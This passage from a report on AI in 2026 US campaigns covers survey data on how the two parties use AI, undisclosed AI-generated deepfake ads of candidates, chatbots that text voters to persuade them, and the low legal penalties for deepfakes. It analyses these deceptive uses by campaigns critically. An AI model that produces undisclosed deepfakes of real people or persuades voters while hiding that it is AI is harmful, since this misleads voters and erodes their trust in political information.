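Consultants' ethical views changed much less than campaigns' behaviour. AAPC asked its members about using AI to make a realistic recording of a candidate reading a quote that had only appeared in print. In 2026, 14% called this ethical if the ad did not disclose the use of AI, compared with 10% in 2025, a difference well within sampling error. With disclosure, 48% called it ethical and 40% unethical.

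During the week of that survey, the Republican Senate committee did something similar on video, releasing its ad of an AI-generated Talarico reading his old posts. The ad had no disclosure, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Some Republican strategists see no problem with such ads. One told AAPC that AI dramatisations are "ethically no different than actors". The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reported that Eric Wilson, who directs the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation, considers AI videos of opponents acceptable if they reflect real statements.

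### Why the parties differed

Both surveys found large differences between the parties. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports the 68 professionals' results by party.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work every day | 64% | 49% | AAPC |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on campaigns | 59% | 27% | AAPC |
| Use AI to make images, video or audio | 61% | 25% | Anchor Change |
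| Use AI for ad creative | 68% | 39% | Anchor Change |
| Have a formal AI policy | 10% | 32% | Anchor Change |
| Worry at least somewhat about voter backlash | 52% | 61% | Anchor Change |
| Think AI will be essential within one or two cycles | 65% | 86% | Anchor Change |

Katie Harbath, who writes Anchor Change, thinks Democrats hold back because they worry more about voters' reactions. Her data barely support this, because the parties differ by only 9 points in their concern about backlash. With about 30 people from each party, a gap of less than about 20 points could easily be chance. The 36-point gap in using AI to make images, video or audio is much more likely to be real.

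Democrats have other reasons for caution. Axios reports that many Democratic operatives worry about privacy and about losing their jobs to AI. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allows Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks.

Democrats also had a political reason to avoid AI ads. They presented the Republican ads as typical of a party that does not care about the truth, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). They would have struggled to make that accusation while running deepfakes of their own.

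The gap between the parties may not last. Democratic consultants' daily use of AI rose from 28% in 2025 to 49% in 2026, above the 44% Republicans reported in 2025. Republicans could also become more cautious if voters turn against the AI industry. In a Gallup poll cited by Rogelberg, 63% of Republicans opposed building data centres in their area.

### Text conversations with voters

Even candidates who dislike AI have started using it to talk to voters. Ace Parsi, a Democratic House candidate in West Virginia, told CBS News that he is "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. Yet his campaign used AI chatbots to text voters. He said this was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, but justified it as another way to make people feel that someone was listening.

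A campaign gives a chatbot approved material about the candidate and instructions on how to engage voters. The chatbot answers questions by text, records what each voter cares about and in some cases tries to change the voter's mind. It can hold thousands of conversations a day, far more than staff and volunteers could manage.

The best public figures come from Convos, a company that sells such a service. A Democratic-aligned group hired it to text more than 1 million voters in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race. The messages led to more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, or about one for every 100 voters contacted. A typical ad moves support by roughly one point in a survey. If each conversation were with a different voter and moved support by four points, the effort would have gained about 400 votes. The group's candidate, Chris Taylor, won by a large margin, so the result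 can't show whether the texts helped.

The campaign also learned which questions and frustrations came up most often, and that information may be worth more to it than the votes. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told KSL that campaigns need to be open about using AI for this work. Axios reported that Republicans were also considering AI agents that would phone voters to try to persuade them.

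### Reasons to stop

Jungherr and colleagues found no significant fall in support for parties that used AI deceptively. Yet in a September 2025 Pew Research Center poll, cited by NOTUS, 71% of respondents said they would like a candidate less if they learned AI had written the candidate's speech. Many voters may also never learn that a campaign used AI. Only 12% of the 68 campaign professionals said they always disclose it in material for voters, and Harbath suspects that fear of voters' reaction is one reason more don't.

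The legal risk is small in most states. Breaking Texas' 30-day ban is a misdemeanour, but sponsors can release a deepfake before the ban begins. Oregon's maximum fine of $10,000 is less than half the $24,000 that a campaign saves in the example above, so even a campaign that was sure to be fined would save money by using AI. Prison terms like Maryland's are a stronger deterrent, at least in theory. Most AAPC members were familiar with disclosure laws and proposals, but most had not changed their approach because of them.

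Damage to a candidate's credibility is harder to measure and could last longer. Some operatives told Axios that deepfakes could make voters think the people behind them are dishonest, or annoy voters who are tired of AI videos. Candidates risk the most because their names are on their own ads. Outside groups with unfamiliar names have little reputation to lose, so they may keep running deepfakes after candidates stop.

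One Republican consultant warned the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) that unregulated use of AI could destroy the consulting industry's "remaining credibility" because voters would no longer know what to believe. A firm that makes a misleading ad receives the whole fee but bears only a small part of that damage, so this risk alone is unlikely to stop it from making the ad.

### Plans for 2028

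Neither party's national committee appears to have announced plans for AI ads in the 2028 presidential election. Wisecup came closest to a commitment after the election when he wrote that he would never again plan the messages for a big campaign without trying them on simulated voters first.

*You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that the Democratic adviser Doug Sosnik called 2028 "the first AI campaign" at a Harvard event in September 2026, before the midterms. Sara Fagen, a data and technology consultant who worked for President George W. Bush, predicted that a campaign would eventually send 20 million voters 20 million different campaigns at the push of a button, though probably not by 2028.

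Sosnik also expects AI to influence where and when campaigns buy ads. For a large campaign, this could be worth much more than the savings on production. Making $5 million of airtime 5% more effective would be worth $250,000, about ten times what the campaign would save by not filming one ad.
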